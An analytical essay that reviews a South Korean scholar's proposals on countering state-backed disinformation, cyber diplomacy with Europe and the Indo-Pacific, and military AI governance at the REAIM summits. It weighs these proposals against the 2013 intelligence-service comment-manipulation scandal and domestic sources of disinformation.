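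Attributing an operation to a state is difficult. In *한국의 디지털 민주주의 수호를 위한 제언* ("Proposals for defending South Korea's digital democracy"), Shin So-hyun (2024) of the Asan Institute for Policy Studies, a Seoul think tank, separates the technical question of how an operation worked from the legal question of who was responsible and the political choice to accuse a state. An investigator may answer one without the others. When South Korea played China at football in the 2023 Asian Games, nearly 90% of the clicks on a cheering page of the Korean portal Daum were for China. Politicians soon argued over whether Chinese users were responsible, but the clicks alone could not show who had made them, let alone whether Beijing had asked for them.

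In November 2023 the National Cyber Security Center and private companies published a report on Chinese influence activity through websites posing as news outlets. By January 2024 the intelligence service had attributed about 200 such sites to Chinese media promotion companies, according to Asia Business Daily. This is good evidence of a foreign operation, but linking the companies to the Chinese state requires further evidence.

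Song's closest answer to this problem is cooperation with allies. Her 2025 brief lists three joint public warnings that Seoul issued, with Britain in November 2023, with Germany in February 2024, and with Britain and the United States that July. But all three concerned North Korean hacking or espionage, where investigators can examine malware and intrusions. A false story repeated by thousands of real people leaves them less to examine. Song also argues that practical cooperation between military and intelligence agencies should take priority over publicly "naming and shaming" attackers. This may be sensible diplomacy, but it makes it harder for citizens to check whether the agencies have blamed the right country.

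### Domestic disinformation

Much of South Korea's disinformation comes from South Koreans. Park's *Institutional and Societal Mechanisms against Disinformation* contrasts Taiwan, which faces coordinated Chinese campaigns, with South Korea, where the main causes are internal, including partisan polarisation and a financially fragile media sector. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, reaches a similar conclusion in *Resisting Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference*. It describes domestic actors who exploited far-right ideas, disinformation about gender and stories of foreign interference, in a campaign that culminated in an attempted coup.

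The stories of foreign interference pose the most difficulty for Song's argument. After parliament impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol, right-wing YouTubers claimed that "99 Chinese spies" had been arrested at the National Election Commission and that the American military had flown them to Okinawa. The news agency AFP reported that experts considered the wider narrative of Chinese election meddling homegrown, arising from political rivalry and long-standing anti-Chinese feeling. The alarm about a foreign influence operation was itself disinformation, and an agency that expected China to be behind every false story would have struggled to correct it.

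None of this refutes Song, who is writing only about state-backed disinformation. China does try to influence South Korean policy. The Stimson Center's *Implications of Chinese Influence Operations for South Korea and the US-ROK Alliance* describes how Beijing used economic coercion, which required no secret accounts, after Seoul agreed in 2016 to host an American missile defence system. International IDEA also says governments should treat foreign interference as a constant and acknowledges that it could be decisive where democracy is already eroding. But if most of the problem is domestic, a response built around the army and the intelligence service would either miss most of it or draw those institutions into domestic politics.

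Song's account of the attacker's aim makes the second outcome more likely. People also lose trust in a government and form movements from below when it has behaved badly. Mass protests helped to bring down President Park Geun-hye in 2017, and a nervous official could have described them in Song's words. International IDEA warns that officials can use anti-disinformation policies against legitimate dissent, and says domestic actors in Georgia have already done so. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation (2023) found that such measures in the Indo-Pacific tended to strengthen existing regimes as well as counter foreign operations.

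### The 2013 manipulation scandal

South Korea has a particular reason to worry about giving this work to soldiers and spies. In 2013 it emerged that the National Intelligence Service and the military's Cyber Command had manipulated South Korean public opinion online, which is roughly what Song wants such bodies to stop foreign states from doing. Koreans call it the "comments affair", after the comments that officials posted, and the Asan Institute's press release connects it with the 2012 presidential election. The Supreme Court upheld convictions in rulings that Shin dates to 2018 and 2020.

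Shin argues that the scandal made the subject taboo and left South Korea behind other democracies, but that it does not excuse further delay in responding to foreign operations. Shin objects to giving this work to the country's one dominant intelligence service, because people will suspect it of misusing what it collects if it also monitors political conversation. The work also requires openness with the public, which an intelligence service is poorly suited to provide.

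Some other democracies have not made the choice that Song attributes to the West. According to Shin, Britain's counter-disinformation unit was part of the science and technology ministry in early 2024. It did not monitor political debate or report posts by journalists and politicians to the platforms. The European Union gave the task to its diplomatic service. France placed its agency under the prime minister's defence and security secretariat, but had an ethics committee supervise it.

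Song's 2024 article does not mention the scandal. She calls for cooperation between government and the private sector, and for giving civil society relevant information quickly, which would help outsiders notice mistakes. But neither would stop an agency from abusing its powers, and her first priority is to strengthen South Korea's capacity to monitor its cyberspace. If the agencies use AI for that monitoring, they add the dangers discussed in *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence* (Lahmann, Custers and Scott, 2025). The omission is more noticeable because she sits on the advisory committee of the Cyber Operations Command, the successor to one of the two bodies involved in the scandal.

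The scandal also creates a practical problem for her proposal. NIDS points out that people without time to examine a claim judge it by who is speaking, and that an official denial can make a rumour seem more likely to be true if they distrust the government. If the National Intelligence Service announces that a damaging story about the president is a foreign fabrication, many South Koreans will remember the comments affair and wonder what the agency is hiding.

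## Her advice to South Korea on hybrid threats, military AI and technology rivalry

In her April 2025 lecture, Song contrasted South Korea's highly ranked digital infrastructure with its weak cybersecurity resources and coordination, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation. In her November 2025 brief, she treated the infrastructure as part of the problem too, because high connectivity gives attackers more ways in.

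In the brief, Song said the main obstacle to cybersecurity cooperation with Europe was "Seoul's diplomatic caution" toward the major regional powers. She saw no significant cultural or structural barrier. South Korea had no comprehensive cybersecurity law and too few skilled staff, but she did not think either justified passivity.

South Korea needs someone with authority over several ministries to improve coordination, and it can be less cautious only if its president is willing to annoy Beijing. Song's two diagnoses are compatible, since the lecture dealt with defence at home and the brief with partners abroad. Even with bolder diplomacy, though, a government short of analysts will struggle to staff the joint bodies she wants.

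### What she recommends

Almost all of Song's domestic advice comes from one paragraph at the end of her September 2024 article. She does not name a lead agency, estimate costs or say what new legal powers her proposals would need.

Song's first priority is for South Korea to get better at monitoring and understanding what happens in its cyberspace. She puts this ahead of "the weaponisation of brain science", which includes developing neuro-weapons, but doesn't say whether the country should eventually develop them. Monitoring would require analysts, data from the platforms and a rule about what officials may look at. Public posts are fairly easy to collect, but many rumours travel through private group chats, which the state can watch only by reading people's messages.

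She also wants ministries and private organisations to imagine attacks in advance and rehearse a national crisis together. They would prepare manuals for responding to false narratives that an attacker might spread about military, political, social or environmental matters. This is sound advice, because officials who have already argued about who speaks and who checks the facts will lose less time in a real crisis. CSIS's *South Korea's Integrated Cyber Defense Framework* describes a related problem with cyberattacks, which is that attackers lose little when they fail and gain a lot when they succeed. Prepared responses can reduce what an attacker gains from a false narrative, though the attacker will still lose little if it fails.

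Song next recommends a strategic communication system spanning all ministries and a platform for sharing information. She expects these to help the government verify reports, decide quickly and respond to the crisis. The platform is the easier of the two, because ministries that agree to share a database can still disagree about what to announce. Somebody has to settle those disputes, and Song doesn't say who should.

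Song wants South Korea to involve private bodies in monitoring, keep civil society informed, and improve the public's outlook on security (안보관). Improving that outlook could mean teaching people to spot forged documents, which few would oppose, or teaching them the government's view of North Korea. South Koreans would need to know which she means, given the country's history of officials shaping public opinion.

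Her last recommendation is closer intelligence cooperation with allies and friendly countries. She proposes joint arrangements in the Indo-Pacific for strategic communication and brain research, but doesn't say what the brain research should be for. Studying how people judge false reports under stress would help with the threat South Korea already faces. Research on how to disrupt an enemy's brain would prepare for one that remains speculative.

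### An invented crisis

Suppose a fire breaks out one Saturday night at a fuel depot near the American base in Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul. Within an hour, thousands of people have seen a forged Defence Ministry notice warning that the smoke is poisonous and that the Americans are secretly evacuating their families. A foreign operation runs some of the accounts spreading the notice, but most belong to frightened residents, several of whom truthfully report a strange smell.

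Under Song's plan, monitors might spot that forty accounts had posted a fake Defence Ministry notice in the same minute. That is a useful clue, but finding out who runs the accounts could take weeks. The ministry already knows it didn't issue the notice, so it can deny it as soon as a journalist calls.

The smoke is harder to deal with, because a crisis manual could tell officials who measures the air and who signs the announcement, but it can't supply the readings. The fire service, the environment ministry and the American command each know part of what happened. If the communication system requires them to agree on one message, the public will hear nothing until the slowest of them is ready. If the Defence Ministry saves time by denying any leak, and instruments detect a small one at midnight, the forgers will appear to have told the truth. It would be safer for each body to publish what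 it knows under its own name and admit what it hasn't checked yet.

Then officials ask the big internet portals for help. Removing a forged government notice is easy to defend. But a manual of expected false narratives lists stories by what they claim, and a true report can make the same claim as a false one. An official with "toxic leak near a US base" on his list may also ask the portals to remove residents' posts about a real smell. Some of those residents will conclude, as the forgers wanted, that the government is hiding something.

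The American command can help at once by saying whether it has ordered an evacuation, and the allies would help trace the operation later. Since Song prefers quiet cooperation to public accusations, the residents might never learn who forged the notice.

In this crisis, rehearsals and prompt publication do more good than the monitoring that Song puts first, and they require much less power over citizens. Monitoring would matter more in a slow campaign, where fake accounts spend months building an audience and no single lie is important enough for a ministry to deny.

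### Cyber diplomacy in the Indo-Pacific and Europe

Korea University lists an IFANS report by Song under the date 17 February 2025. Its title translates as "Recent cyber threats and South Korea's Indo-Pacific cybersecurity diplomacy strategy". Her November brief covers the same subject in relation to Europe. It deals mainly with hacking, and she bases her case for cooperation on shared enemies.

Some of that case is well supported. She reports that the South Korean military recorded over 9,200 attempted intrusions in the first half of 2025, about 45% more than a year earlier, and that most of them probably came from North Korea. North Korean IT workers have also posed as freelancers from other countries to get jobs at companies in Germany, Britain and Portugal. Their wages help pay for Pyongyang's weapons programmes.

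Song cites two other sets of figures that need care. Microsoft found that the United States received 42% of North Korean attacks between July 2022 and June 2023, South Korea 16%, and Europe and Central Asia 18%. But Microsoft can count only the attacks it sees, and it probably sees American networks better than Korean ones. The second set, from the EU's cybersecurity agency, covers the most active state-aligned attackers and gives 47% for Russia, 43% for China and 36% for North Korea. These add up to 126%, so they can't be shares of a single total.

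She also writes that North Korean hackers stole more than $2.17 billion in cryptocurrency from European companies in early 2025. The figure probably covers victims worldwide, not just European companies, because North Korea's largest known theft in that period took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai.

Song's most alarming forecast is that North Korea and Russia, which signed a partnership treaty in June 2024, will combine their skills in joint operations against Europe. The treaty gives them a reason to cooperate, and North Korean soldiers have fought for Russia. But she cites no joint cyberattack by the two countries, and North Korea's hackers may not want to share their methods or what they steal.

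She makes three proposals:

- A regular Euro–Pacific cyber defence exercise with companies as well as governments, including discussion-based drills on disinformation and strategic communication.
- A joint statement of aims and a centre where analysts from both sides would share intelligence and issue early warnings.
- Wider use of NATO's format for working with Australia, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, with projects such as cybersecurity aid for Southeast Asian countries.

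The exercise has the most to build on. South Korea has taken part in Locked Shields, run by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, since 2019. In April 2023 it sent more than sixty people from eleven institutions, including the National Intelligence Service and energy and financial organisations. A joint South Korean-Dutch team won the Dutch-led CyberNet exercise three years in a row. A joint South Korean-British team won a British-led exercise in 2024 and 2025, and South Korea hosted the 2025 event.

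Those victories show that South Korean specialists work well with foreigners on technical problems. They provide little evidence about the weakness Song identified in April, because ministers who must agree on a public statement face a different task from engineers defending a network. Her proposed drills on strategic communication would come closer to testing it, provided that senior officials attend in person.

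The intelligence centre would be harder to set up, because its members would need rules on secrecy and on handling information about their own citizens. A false story from abroad soon gains thousands of domestic supporters, and a foreign government has no obvious need for those supporters' names.

### What the government has adopted

Seoul was already doing some of what Song recommended before she published her article. CSIS's *South Korea's 2024 Cyber Strategy* describes a government strategy from February 2024 whose five tasks include coordination with industry and cooperation with other countries. The strategy went further than Song on the use of force, declaring that stronger defences had "limits" and that the country should respond offensively to North Korea and others. Seoul also had an agreement with Washington, which CSIS's *Mutual Defense in Cyberspace* describes as covering AI and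 quantum computing and leaving room for new threats.

South Korea later took steps that came closer to addressing her concerns. In November 2024 it adopted a Security and Defence Partnership with the European Union that has fifteen areas of cooperation. Song says these include hybrid threats, strategic communication and foreign manipulation of information. In July 2025 the Foreign Ministry and KAIST, a leading science university, brought together experts from government, business and academia to discuss hybrid threats, according to the ministry's *Roundtable Held in Preparation for 2025 "World Emerging Security Forum"* (2025).

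None of these steps creates the system spanning all ministries that she called for. The partnership commits two governments to cooperate on certain subjects, and the roundtable was a discussion. The similarity between these steps and her ideas is also weak evidence that she influenced policy, because officials and scholars in Seoul read the same NATO papers and attend the same meetings.

In July 2025, South Korea also published its first official position on how international law applies in cyberspace. According to Shin's September 2025 brief for the Asan Institute, the government accepts that sovereignty and the ban on intervening in other states' affairs both apply there. This gives limited support to Song's claim that state-backed disinformation challenges sovereignty, because unlawful intervention traditionally involves coercion, and tricking foreign voters does not obviously coerce them.

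Shin's August 2025 proposals for President Lee Jae-myung's government contrast most clearly with Song's advice. Shin starts from Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American and British surveillance of foreigners. Collecting intelligence from foreign networks can infringe sovereignty and human rights, but in a connected world states can't avoid it. Other democracies have therefore passed laws to authorise it. Under such laws, operators know they are acting legally, supervisors can limit collection to what is necessary, and the state can better protect its operators if another country complains.

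Song wants the capacity built, while Shin asks what would make its use lawful. Legality matters more for Song's proposal than for Shin's, because she wants to monitor South Korea's own cyberspace, where most of the people talking are citizens. She is right that the lack of a new law is no excuse for skipping joint exercises, which can go ahead without one. Monitoring is different, because an agency that builds the system before there is a law will have a strong interest in one that permits whatever the system already does.

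### Military AI and the REAIM summits

Song discussed military AI most directly in a newspaper column, *Achievements and Challenges of the REAIM High-Level Summit*, about the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit in Seoul on 9–10 September 2024. The Netherlands and South Korea began the summits in The Hague in 2023 to widen a debate that had focused on autonomous weapons, according to *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

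The Seoul summit adopted a Blueprint for Action, which most of the column explains with evident approval. Song highlights the point that the world does not yet fully understand the risks of military AI and cannot predict them well. AI should support disarmament and must not help weapons of mass destruction to spread. Because countries face different threats, talks on rules should be open to all of them. She regards help for developing countries as a precondition, since a government that doesn't understand the technology can't usefully negotiate its rules.

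She also reports the Blueprint's principle that governance of military AI must include the data that shape its algorithms. This part of the Blueprint is closest to her own work, yet she doesn't connect it with her forecast of attacks on training data. She could have asked whether states should promise not to corrupt each other's training data, or at least the data behind systems that advise on nuclear weapons. Such a promise would be hard to verify, like most promises about covert action.

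*The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), takes a more practical approach to the same area, covering what armies should check before they rely on AI to support their decisions. A state can run these checks on its own systems without trusting its rivals.

Song concludes that military strength will not be enough as South Korea adopts military AI. The government will also need to manage crises involving AI and persuade other countries that its policy is credible. She praises the Foreign and Defence Ministries for preparing the summit together and presenting a "unified message" on a sensitive subject. This is a small example of the coordination she finds lacking elsewhere, although in a crisis officials may have only an hour to agree on their wording, rather than the many months they have before a conference.

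The column is a generous account of the summit. Song counts participants from 96 countries, but RSIS puts the number that endorsed the Blueprint at more than 60. Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) reports that China, India and Israel declined to endorse it. The hosts had excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. Song mentions none of this, though she stresses that talks should exclude no one. Her summary of the Blueprint also leaves out international law and human oversight, which the foundation singles out as important parts of the document. She mentions human control only in connection with the 2023 summit.

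Rules on military AI matter most for countries with powerful armies, and a text without Russia or China places no new limits on two of them. There is still a good case for leaving Russia out, since it would have been odd to discuss responsible warfare with a government that was bombing Ukrainian cities. RSIS says that even the countries that endorsed the Blueprint will achieve little unless they commit resources to carrying it out. Song's call to help developing countries has the same problem, because she doesn't say who would pay.

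She expected the summit to have a significant impact on future rules for AI, but events since then have made her optimism harder to share. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced a third summit for September 2025 in A Coruña, Spain, but it took place in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries there endorsed its declaration, fewer than before, and the United States joined China in not endorsing it.

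### Rivalry between the United States and China

Song's remarks on technology rivalry are brief. In her 2024 article, she notes that AI, quantum computing, space systems and other new technologies are speeding up competition between states and the development of advanced weapons. In her 2025 brief, she treats the rivalry between Washington and Beijing as a cause of cyber threats. She doesn't discuss computer chips or export controls in either piece, or say how South Korean companies should divide their business between the two powers.

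On security, she groups South Korea with the "liberal" bloc against an "authoritarian" one and wants it to cooperate more openly with Europe and NATO. She acknowledges that South Korea's growing role in the Locked Shields exercise reportedly displeased China, but doesn't consider the possible consequences. Seoul has a reason for the caution she criticises, because Beijing put economic pressure on it over the American missile defence system. Her advice may still be right, since a joint exercise is much less provocative than a missile battery. The intelligence centre would be more provocative than an exercise, especially if its analysts published findings about China.
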